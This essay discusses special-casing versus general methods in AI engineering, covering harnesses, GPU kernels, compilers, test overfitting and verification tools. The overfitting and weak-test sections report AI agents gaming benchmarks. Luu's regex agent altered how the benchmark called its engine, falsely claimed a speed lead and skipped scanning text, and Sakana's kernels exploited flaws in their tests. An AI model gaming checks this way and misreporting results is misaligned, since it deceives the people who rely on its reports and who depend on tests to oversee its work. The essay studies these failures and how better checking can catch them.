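A model's architecture, the layout of its layers, can have special cases too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The first two attend only to nearby tokens. Each of the other 38 runs in one of three modes, Full, Reindex or Reuse, which differ in how much attention work the layer shares with other layers. The layout is regular enough to describe briefly. The next 18 layers form three groups of six, each with one Full layer followed by five Reuse layers. The last 20 form five groups of four, each with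 one Full or Reindex layer followed by three Reuse layers.

Engineers chose a repeating pattern here, but a program could search for a better, less regular one. In automated architecture search, a program proposes a layout, trains a small model with it, records the score and uses the results to choose what to try next. Three modes in 38 layers allow 3³⁸ layouts, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of them, even if most can be ruled out as obviously useless. AI agents could narrow the search by proposing sensible candidates, but each candidate still needs a training run, and cheap labor doesn't lower the cost of the computing it uses.

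The layout that works best in small models also may not work best in large ones, just as nanochat's best batch size changed with the number of layers. A search would have to compare layouts at several model sizes before anyone could trust the result, and the comparison at the largest size would be the most expensive.

An architecture falls between separable and absorbed, no matter who designs it. Its special cases are in a readable configuration file, but training fitted the weights to that layout, so an engineer who changed a layer from Reuse to Full would probably have to retrain the model.

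### Harnesses

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Harnesses are easy to fill with exceptions because many of them can be written in plain English. In *The Bitter Lesson for Harness Builders*, dyb, a security specialist, lists the parts of a harness that took three years to build. They include separate agents for analyzing papers and making slides, 50 memory slots with rules for pruning them, and a long file of instructions on tone and format. Now dyb thinks that better models make most of this a hindrance, and deletes 20% of the instruction file every month, restoring only what turns out to matter. If nothing were restored, about 7% of the file would remain after a year. The post gives no measurements.

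Companies have trimmed harnesses too. In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, Raykar reports that OpenAI cut its coding agent's prompt from about 300 lines to about 100 when it released GPT-5 Codex. Raykar still recommends hand-built workflows where a model isn't yet good enough, as long as they are easy to remove.

In most tests on software bugs, elaborate harnesses matter less with better models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines, scored 76.8%, and the far more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. DeepSeek ran its V4.1 model in eight harness setups, and the two minimal ones came first and second on both of its coding tests, scoring 74.2% and 72.6% on one of them, against 65.5% for the worst setup. DeepSeek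 had trained the model in several of these harnesses, including one of the minimal ones, which may have helped. But other models also manage with very little tooling. In *RIFT* (2026), where agents rebuild interactive worlds in physics simulators, three recent models scored 22 to 42 points with a single command-line tool and 18 to 44 in Claude Code, Anthropic's full coding harness.

Harder and more open-ended tasks give a different result. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a minimal and a complex harness. The complex harness helped less with bug repair as models got stronger, but with larger jobs, such as writing a whole program, it could help strong models more than weak ones. The researchers then added parts to the minimal harness one at a time. File tools and helper agents made for the task gave the most reliable gains, while general-purpose helper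 agents could lower the score. This is evidence for special-casing, at least on the task they studied.

Small models also depend heavily on the harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights and found that a larger model didn't make up for a bad harness. *Mingbird* (2026) cites one study in which changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points, and another in which leading models changed places in the ranking.

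In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison of general and task-specific harnesses. They used an automated process to analyze an agent's failures and write a harness for each of three kinds of task. They then ran two large models with these harnesses and with plain mini-SWE-agent.

| Task | Model | Minimal harness | Special harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% | 77.0% |
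| Editing spreadsheets | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Using simulated apps | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0% | 91.1% |
| Using simulated apps | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Working out how to make a chemical | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 56.0% |
| Working out how to make a chemical | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 66.0% |

The differences on spreadsheets and GPT-5.6 Sol's small loss on apps each amount to one test item. The special harness made a large difference only where the model did badly without it. If that holds generally, better models will make many of today's special harnesses useless, and people will use cheap AI labor to write new ones for whatever the models still can't do.

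A harness is separable because its rules are in files that people can read and delete. Ye and colleagues then turned their harnesses into absorbed special cases. A second agent read the special harness and watched a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, work in the minimal one. Whenever the small model proposed a step that went against the special harness's guidance, the second agent replaced it with a corrected step. The researchers trained the small model on the corrected records, then removed the special harness and the second agent. The model's average success rate rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% it had reached with the special harnesses before training. Each task also took 27 to 86% fewer tokens, and a single model could learn all three harnesses at once, without a router.

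This makes a good business case for absorbing a harness, but it makes some of the company's rules less reliable. Some of the special harness's rules were code that blocked a risky action every time a condition was met. The trained model only tends to avoid such actions, and on average it recovered 82.3% of the behaviors that the special harnesses had added. A company that needs a rule to hold every time would have to keep it in code. Even dyb, who wants to get rid of nearly everything else, would keep formal proofs, regulatory rules and human review of changes to important infrastructure.

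## What pulls engineering back toward general methods?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument that special-cased systems eventually lose to general methods, and it is based on 70 years of AI research. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computers they have now. If that were true, building in their knowledge of a problem would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help for a while. Then much more computing power arrives, the built-in knowledge stops helping or gets in the way, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes the specialized one.

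Chess is Sutton's first example. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solids called generalized cylinders, or hand-designed features known as SIFT. Neural networks replaced all of these. They keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image.

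Michael Nielsen, who writes as an outsider to the field, replied that Deep Blue was a hybrid. It evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For example, when a pawn blocked a rook's path but could capture an enemy pawn, one rule gave the rook about half the value it would have with a clear path. This rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

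DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton. But Nielsen guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He complains that a lesson about what wins "ultimately" gives no guidance for the next five or ten years. A company that replaces its model every six months mostly cares about the short run, so a special kernel that pays for itself in two months is worth having even if Sutton is right about the long run.

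Language models are an awkward case for both sides. Sutton told Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that the analogy with games doesn't extend to language models, because a Go program can generate its own experience but facts and language have to keep coming from people.

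### Did general methods win because labor was scarce?

The same history fits a rival explanation. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, while expert labor grew much more slowly. General methods may have won because they used the input that was becoming abundant. If so, the lesson should weaken once AI makes labor abundant too.

Sutton's essay gives this some support. He says that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but that researchers have limited time and grow attached to approaches they have invested in. AI labor could largely remove both obstacles, since a company can put a thousand agents on each approach and drop whichever does worse. But Sutton also says that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale, and more labor doesn't fix that. In Go, he writes, attempts to use human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse" once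 programs could search effectively at scale. A labor shortage would explain why that knowledge fell behind, but not why it did harm.

We can't settle the matter from the historical cases, because compute grew faster than labor in all of them. But we can ask how the benefit of a particular special case changes as compute grows. A rule that a certain rook will soon be strong is less useful to a chess program that can search far enough ahead to reach that point. A kernel that does a multiplication with 10% less computing still saves 10% after the company buys a hundred times as many chips, so the saving is worth a hundred times as much. Growth in compute therefore makes much hand-built chess knowledge less valuable and a tuned kernel more valuable, at least until the chip or the model changes.

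AI engineers also blur Sutton's distinction between general methods and built-in human knowledge. He recommends search and learning because they scale with compute, and he wants AI that can discover things instead of AI that contains what people have discovered. An agent that writes a thousand kernels and keeps the fastest is using compute to search, and the result may be full of special cases that no person had to think of.

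### Could hand-coded AI come back?

In an online debate started by Patel's question about hand-coded AI, a former robotics developer thought that even huge numbers of superintelligent programmers would probably fail. The commenter challenged readers to write a function that counts the palm trees in a 4K color image, which is about 25 million numbers (3,840 × 2,160 × 3). More programmers wouldn't make "palm tree" a sharper category, since a tree may be half hidden or painted on a wall. Any program that handles such cases has to turn millions of numbers into probabilities, so by this argument it will end up as enormous tables of numbers with some complications on top, much like a neural network. The commenter guessed that the programmers could write a chatbot by hand with enormous effort, but that anyone could fool it with a new trick.

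Another commenter defended a partial return to built-in knowledge for tasks with little data. Newton's laws predict the positions of the planets better than a network trained on 10,000 observations, and they need far fewer observations. A robot, or an agent learning a new job, also sees few examples. Nielsen's essay includes similar cases from physics, where ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems until researchers build in the known symmetries. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

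Another objection is that the same labor would achieve more if companies used it for deep learning. Instead of writing rules for palm trees, programmers could collect better images or improve the training method.

The argument about fuzzy categories hardly affects kernels, which have exact specifications, but it does count against an agent's harness when its rules are meant to sort or judge text. *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems* (Goedecke, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent for a tool to flag contradictions between stored notes. A language model can read the notes and look for contradictions, but the agent spent weeks on a system that translated them into formal logic, which could not work. When the user finally asked why, the agent explained that this was a known problem with no solution. Goedecke's own agents kept trying to sort flashcards by keyword. Cheap AI labor can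 evidently produce elaborate special cases that work worse than the general method.

The argument that labor has better uses also applies to special-casing within deep learning, but only when the two uses compete for the same labor. An engineer who spends ten weeks on a kernel can't spend them on training methods. With cheap agents, a company can do both if it has enough chips for the training experiments, and kernel work needs few chips. Scarce data favors special cases, because a company that has seen a rare failure only three times can write a rule for it but may not be able to train it away.

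### Overfitting

An optimizer can also fit its work too closely to the test. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu had an agent build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as dates or email addresses. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop for a month with almost no supervision. It optimized for rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of speed tests, and Luu told it not to overfit. By the end, it reported that its engine, FRE, was 1.4 times as fast on rebar as Rust's standard regex engine, which is one of the fastest.

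Luu then tried FRE on tests the agent had not seen, taken from the search program ripgrep. FRE took about ten times as long as Rust's engine on these, and on some it was so slow that Luu didn't wait for it to finish. Next, Luu told the agent that hidden tests existed and would decide its score. This worked much better than the instruction not to overfit. FRE improved until it took 2.4 times as long as Rust's engine overall, and four times as long on the tests that seemed to matter most.

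The original claim was also false. The agent had changed how the benchmark called its engine, and when Luu corrected this, FRE was 1.5 times slower than Rust's engine on rebar. After a few more hours of work, the agent claimed another lead, and Luu soon found more cheating. In one test, FRE had to count the matches of a pattern that covers the whole text, and it returned the count without scanning the text.

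People did this long before AI. Sun once found a compiler trick that made one program in a well-known processor benchmark run 12 times as fast. Skilled engineers spent a lot of time looking for such tricks, but an agent in a loop can now find them cheaply.

Overfitting is a weaker objection when the test is the company's real workload, because the aim is then to fit that workload closely. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu admits to knowing nothing about how people generally use regexes, but there was plenty of data on Luu's own searches. An agent combined ripgrep with a part of FRE that compiles patterns to machine code, so that a long search could switch to the compiled version partway through. This made the longer searches about 7% faster on representative queries held back for testing.

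Brooker, the Amazon engineer who predicted software of this kind, warned that it may also overfit if the workload changes in ways the old data don't reflect. A rare bad case can cancel a small gain. If all queries normally take equally long and become 7% faster, but one in a thousand now takes 100 times as long, the average query takes about 3% longer. A company would want to test on recent queries that its agent hasn't seen, and keep the general engine for anything unusual.

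Cheap AI labor can also make it practical to build a better general engine. Eddie Aftandilian and colleagues at Google once wanted a new regex library, estimated that it would take two engineer-years, and never built it because they couldn't justify the cost. Aftandilian has since built it as a spare-time project called SafeRE. Agents wrote the code, while he divided up the work, reviewed the results and corrected the agents. At the $1 million salary used earlier, two engineer-years would have cost $2 million.

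### Obsolescence

A special case loses its value when the model or the chip changes, and the company pays for its upkeep until then. In the earlier example, a 2% saving on a $5 million yearly bill is worth about $8,300 a month. The agent's version cost $15,000 including checking and pays for itself in just under two months. The engineer's version cost $202,000 and takes two years, by which time the company has replaced the model several times. Faster turnover favors general tools over both versions, but the agent's can still pay for itself at rates of turnover much too fast for the engineer's.

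Agents can also rewrite special-case code when new hardware makes it outdated. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *CAKE* that their agents took a large fused kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which other engineers had written for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and rewrote it for Blackwell. At the two sizes tested, the new kernel took about 15 to 18% less time on the chip than FlashInfer's code for the same job.

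Some developers keep a general version next to the fast one. The serving program vLLM is changing its internals to run as fast as possible on the newest hardware, so PyTorch's compiler can no longer handle a whole model in one piece. This may cause trouble for people with older GPUs, other kinds of accelerator or unusual models. According to PyTorchKR's *vLLM의 하드웨어에 구애받지 않는 모델* (2026), a Korean version of a post about the change, vLLM is therefore adding layers that don't depend on particular hardware. On an H100, their throughput is within 3.4% of the native version's, averaged over three recent models. Closing that gap would save up to about $170,000 a year on a $5 million bill but only $1,700 on a $50,000 bill, so small users lose little by staying with the general layers.

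### Do agents still need a compiler?

People write shared tools partly because solving the same problem separately would take too much work. Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, asks whether people will still collaborate when an agent can build exactly what each of them needs. Compilers are the most important shared tool for kernels, and engineers now disagree about whether agents should bypass them.

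Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, tried to replace most of a compiler with an AI model. The Triton compiler normally translates a kernel into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, through several human-designed intermediate forms. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra write the PTX directly from the Triton code and revise it after each round of tests and timings. They tried twelve common kernels on three generations of NVIDIA chips, and ten kernels from recent papers on the B200 alone. Each kernel had a fixed problem size.

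| Kernel | Speed relative to the Triton compiler's output |
|---|---|
| Four simple activation functions | Within about 1% |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 0.83 on the H100, about equal on the other two chips |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 1.61 on the H100, 1.15 on the L40S, about equal on the B200 |
| Convolution | 1.17 to 2.23 |
| BitDelta, which packs weights into single bits | 3.34 on the B200 |

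The largest gains came from rearrangements that the Triton compiler doesn't attempt. For BitDelta, the new code unpacks the bits straight into the form that the matrix units need. To check that the model was working from the code and not just recalling familiar kernels, the researchers gave it a kernel named after one function, with comments that specified another, and the model followed the code.

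This has only recently become possible. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 of the compiler's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra 1.00. The baseline was ordinary Triton code, without experimental features or hand-written assembly, so these results do not show gains over the best expert-written kernels.

A simple kernel generally costs less than $1.50 in model fees, and a convolution or matrix multiplication kernel costs about $5 to $12. At $12 each, the fifty matrix kernels in the first section's example would cost $600, and supporting a sixth kind of chip would add $120. Engineers could also keep the general Triton code as the source and generate new special cases from it when the chips change, which would make obsolescence much less of a problem.

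Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, objects that having a language model do the translation itself takes too much computation. A conventional program can plan a kernel's use of memory in milliseconds, while a model needs billions of operations for every token it writes. Klaiber compares this to video, where models call an encoding program instead of producing the encoded file token by token. Costa and colleagues accept that their method can cost orders of magnitude more than ordinary compilation, but the company pays only once for a kernel it may run billions of times. Klaiber's objection is stronger for software that has to compile new code while a user waits.

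Klaiber also worries about a translator that may give a different result each time. In five attempts at the same convolution, GPT-6 Astra's best kernels ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 times the compiler's speed. But the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Klaiber expects models to write many kernels and parts of compilers for new chips.

The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, would keep a shared layer but change what it does. Apache TVM (2026) argued in June that languages such as Triton, which hide the chip's details, work well for mature kernels on mature hardware. For new chips, the team built a layer that exposes more of those details. In a November post quoted by Ian Barber (2026) in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, the team argued that agents still need a compiler. Tuning a kernel is a search, and every attempt uses tokens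 and time. A shared layer can reject bad attempts before they run, and it saves each agent from rebuilding the same tools. The team thinks this layer may eventually compile nothing and only help agents understand and verify programs.

*CAKE*, from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon, gives some experimental evidence for this view. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a clustering kernel for the B200 three times through a shared compiler layer and three times directly in CUDA and PTX. The layer checks each program before compiling it and reports which part is wrong. With 80 million tokens per run, the median kernel written through the layer was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned baseline, compared with a median of 0.93 for the direct versions, and took about half as long to develop. The ranges overlapped (1.04 to 1.21 and 0.85 to 1.15), and the test covered one kernel at one size. But when an agent keeps making the same mistake,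 the developers can add a check for it to the layer, which then helps with every later kernel.

The company Together found the opposite for whole serving programs, as Barber reports. Its agents spent about 20% of their time reading source code when they had full access to it, but they produced faster programs than agents that worked through an intermediate form, which couldn't express some of the optimizations even when extended. Adding human expertise didn't help either. A collection of reference knowledge reduced the speedup by 25 to 31% for the same optimization time, and expert-written strategies did worse than a prompt that only asked for the fastest possible forward pass. This looks like a small example of the bitter lesson applied to harnesses, although a different model might make better use of the same help.

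Dropping the compiler doesn't remove the need for shared tools. Costa and colleagues first required each kernel to have a proof from Volta, an existing checker for PTX. Volta didn't support many of the newest instructions, so the agent had to avoid them, and its matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 times the speed of the compiler's version to 0.24 times. The researchers then extended Volta until it could check ten of the twelve common kernels without such limits. This moved some of the work that used to go into the compiler into the checker, and it increased the code that users must trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000.

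OpenAI has moved work from the compiler into individual kernels. Barber describes a conference talk in which Neil Dhar explained how OpenAI uses its coding agent to help remove automatic optimizations from Triton. One such optimization replaced a multiplication followed by an addition with a single combined instruction, which skips a rounding step. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 rounds to 1.23, so subtracting 1.23 leaves zero, while the combined instruction gives 0.0021. An automatic change like this can make a kernel's results hard to predict, so OpenAI took it out of the compiler and wrote the instruction explicitly into each of its own kernels that relied on it. This made the compiler simpler, but somebody now has to maintain the instruction in every one of those kernels. Other companies' kernels had also depended on the old behavior, and when Dhar revealed that the change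 was already in the public version, some engineers hurried to search their code.

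## Can heavily optimized code still be verified?

Testers usually can't require a new kernel to give exactly the same output as the old one, because rounding makes the results of floating-point arithmetic depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, but (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because neighboring numbers at this size are 8 apart and 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

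Optimized kernels often change the order in which numbers are added. Each number in the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices is a sum of 4,096 products. One kernel may add them one after another, while DeepSeek's 8-bit kernel adds them in groups of 128. Both results can be correct and still differ in the last digits.

This is why tests that compare a new kernel with a trusted reference, usually PyTorch's, on random inputs allow a tolerance. If the reference gives 2.000 and the tolerance is 0.01, then 2.004 passes and 2.040 fails. Even the reference's output can change with a setting. According to its documentation, PyTorch by default allows TF32, a less precise number format, for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications.

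A bug can cause errors too small for a test's tolerance to catch. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes one in a kernel that normalizes images. The kernel stores 1/√(*v* + ε), where *v* is the variance of the data and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To recover *v*, it should square the stored number, invert it and subtract ε. It adds ε instead, so its answer is too large by 2ε. If *v* is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the error is 0.002%, which a tolerance of 0.1% would hide. If *v* is 0.00001, the answer is three times the correct value, but the difference is only 0.00002, so a test that allows absolute errors of 0.0001 would still pass it. Vu and Tan warn that an error like this is always in the same direction and can build up over millions of training steps.

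They found 82 bugs in open-source kernel libraries and sorted them by the main reason a test could miss them:

| Why a test can miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only rare input values trigger it | 7 | A function treats an input of exactly 0.5 wrongly |
| It depends on conditions the test doesn't vary | 11 | A sum starts from whatever was left in memory, which is often zero during tests |
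| The damage is outside the output | 6 | A kernel writes 64 correct results and then 4,032 more past the end of the array |
| The error is below the tolerance | 6 | The variance mistake |
| Other gaps in tests, bad memory reads and timing errors | 52 | A kernel pairs up the wrong numbers |

Many of the 52 bugs in the last row are ordinary mistakes. Comparing the kernel with an independent reference at the right setting would expose 40 of the 52, but the libraries' tests didn't cover that setting, left out the comparison, or repeated the kernel's error. Vu and Tan found about one bug for every 29 of the 2,408 kernels they examined. At that rate, the fifty matrix kernels in the earlier example would contain one or two bugs.

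### How many tests do special cases need?

Those fifty kernels cover ten matrix sizes on five kinds of chip. If each needs four versions, one per number format, there are 200 kernels to test. If the serving program also has three features that can be turned on or off and might affect the kernels, there are 1,600 combinations.

At two minutes per test and $2.74 an hour, machine time costs about $18 for 200 tests and $146 for 1,600. Investigating failures may cost far more. If 5% of the 1,600 tests fail and an engineer who costs $500 an hour spends an hour on each, the bill is $40,000.

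A general kernel also needs tests on every chip and in every format, so special cases don't cause all of the testing work. But when one general kernel passes at nine sizes, that is some evidence that it will work at a tenth, because the same code runs, whereas nine separate kernels provide almost no evidence about a tenth. A special kernel only has to work at its own size, however, so testers can cover every size it will run at, which they can't do for a general kernel. Testers also have to check the dispatch rules, since a correct kernel gives wrong answers if the software sends it the wrong inputs.

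### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Anthropic served its Claude models on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips, with different optimizations for each. Three faults overlapped, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives their causes:

| Fault | Cause | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | Software sent some requests to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, rising to 16% |
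| Strange characters | A misconfigured optimization on Google's chips sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine |
| Missing tokens | A compiler bug on Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely token | Haiku 3.5 from August 25 to September 4, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first fault, in a dispatch rule, affected few requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Later messages in a conversation tended to go back to the same server, so some users had trouble repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%.

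The compiler fault took longer to understand. The software chooses the next token from a set of the most probable candidates, which Anthropic selected with an approximate method because it was much faster than an exact one. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, a format in which 0.3012 and 0.3008 are the same number, but Google's compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a token that sometimes went missing. In August 2025, they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

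This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the degradation that users reported. In early August, about eight questions in a 1,000-question benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers, if the benchmark ran on the production system at all. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would have fallen by less than a point, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that gets 80% right. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not lead to a wrong answer.

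Other evidence was hard to use. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, and the complaints seemed contradictory because the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since written more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on production systems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. The approximate method has a clear specification, so a tester could compare its answers with an exact sort at every batch size in use. A wrong result would be much easier to spot there than in a benchmark score. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running on three kinds of hardware was worth the slower development.

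The case partly supports Schmid's worry. Each fault involved a special server setup, a chip-specific optimization or a shortcut for speed. But one bug was in a general compiler, so shared tools can fail too, and their faults can affect every program that uses them. We also cannot tell how many faults Anthropic would have had with simpler software.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should get the same reply every time. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

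All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight wrote "New York City". The two continuations must have had nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one the model chose, and therefore the text it continued from.

Thinking Machines found that a model's answer to the same request can change with the number of other people using the service. A server combines requests from many users into batches, which vary in size with how busy the server is. Kernel libraries add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes, because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size. Engineers often blame the varying answers on parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels in a normal pass through the model return the same result every time for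 the same batch of requests.

The fix is to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for all sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. For attention, a fast kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 to create four pieces of work, then use a different split when the server is busier. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, so it splits the same 1,000 tokens into three full groups and one of 232.

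With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same, but the kernels were considerably slower. On a smaller model, a test that took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with a better attention kernel. That is still 62% longer, though the company had not tuned the kernels much. On a $5 million yearly computing bill, even a 10% slowdown costs $500,000.

This is fairly direct evidence that special cases make checking harder. The outputs varied because the software fitted its computation to each batch size, and using the same computation for every batch size made exact comparison possible again. A tester can then treat any difference between two runs of the same software as a sign that something is wrong. Exact repetition would also help anyone recomputing part of a training run.

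Exact numerical agreement between programs can help training directly. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates its weights, and the two may round differently. In a Thinking Machines experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs gave identical results, training ran smoothly without the correction.

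A company could avoid this problem by making the order of addition part of the specification and letting agents write fast kernels for each size within that limit. The kernels would be somewhat slower than without the limit, since the best order differs between sizes, but agents might recover a good part of the 62%.

### What happens when an agent optimizes against a weak test?

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside users found that some of the kernels exploited weaknesses in the tests instead of doing the work faster. Sakana apologized and said it was revising its results, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

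Sakana's researchers then studied the problem themselves in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Because the tasks have fixed sizes, a kernel could also pass without working at any other size.

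Weak tests do more harm when labor is cheap. Suppose a test passes one in every 1,000 wrong kernels. A person who writes three wrong kernels will very probably have all three rejected, but an agent that writes 10,000 will get about ten through. If these are fast because they skip part of the work, the optimization loop will select them over correct kernels. Similarly, Luu's regex agent learned to count matches without reading the text.

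Lange and colleagues wrote a stricter benchmark with varied inputs and starting states. They also used language models to review kernels before running them on a GPU. Separate reviewers checked for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numbers, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73%. This first filter raised the share of kernels that passed the real tests by up to 30%, but it can't replace those tests. Half the kernels in each reviewer's test set were incorrect. If the reviewer for wrong numbers approves incorrect kernels as often as it rejects correct ones, 27% of the kernels it approves are wrong.

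### Can cheap labor pay for better checking?

Reviewers have improved since then. In spring 2026, Anthropic received another series of quality complaints, this time about changes to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one of the bugs had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that when the company later had two of its models review the faulty change, only the newer one found the bug. This is a single bug, and a reviewer that finds it may still miss others.

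Kernels allow a stronger check because their specifications are exact. An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs give the same answer for every input. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) introduced Volta, which they describe as the first such checker for GPU kernels. Volta can prove equivalence for convolutions, matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention. Costa and colleagues later extended it for their AI compiler.

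RACER, the checker that Vu and Tan used to find the 82 bugs, similarly runs a kernel on letters instead of numbers and records the formula for each output. Suppose one program adds *x* and *y* and squares the result, while another computes *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². A computer algebra program subtracts one formula from the other and gets zero, so the two agree for all values of *x* and *y*. The formulas use exact arithmetic, in which both orders of the 10⁸ sum give 1, so the checker needs no tolerance.

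An old bug in vLLM is a good example because it involves two special cases. Some language models encode each token's position by combining pairs of numbers. Models in the GPT-J style pair neighbors, while models in the GPT-NeoX style pair numbers half a vector apart. vLLM had used the GPT-NeoX kernel for GPT-J models. For a vector of four numbers, *x*₀ to *x*₃, the first output should have been

*c* × *x*₀ − *s* × *x*₁

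but the kernel computed

*c* × *x*₀ − *s* × *x*₂

where *c* and *s* come from a table. The difference is *s* × (*x*₁ − *x*₂). RACER looks for values that make this nonzero, such as *s* = 1, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and returns them as proof of the bug.

Vu and Tan ran RACER on all 2,408 kernels. It proved 70.5% of them equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in any other configuration it tried. It flagged 8.2% as possibly faulty, could not check 20.7% because they used unsupported features, and timed out on the rest. Of the 82 bugs Vu and Tan confirmed by their own review, 76 were new, and the libraries' developers had fixed 29 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared.

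By their estimate, even a test that tried every possible input would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs. NVIDIA's memory checker caught 18 and Volta caught nine. This comparison favors RACER, since the list contains only bugs that RACER helped find, but it shows that the usual tools miss many bugs.

People still inspected the doubtful cases, and they found six of the bugs by reading kernels for which RACER's results were inconclusive. AI agents drafted simple reference programs for some comparisons, which is one way cheap AI labor already helps with checking.

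Each proof covers only one configuration, including one set of array sizes. This is a serious limit for a general kernel, but it matters much less for a special kernel that only runs at one size. Large sizes may still be a problem. In one example, RACER needed 71 seconds for a kernel with 8,192 outputs, and a kernel that produces a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 2,000 times as many.

### Proofs that a machine checks

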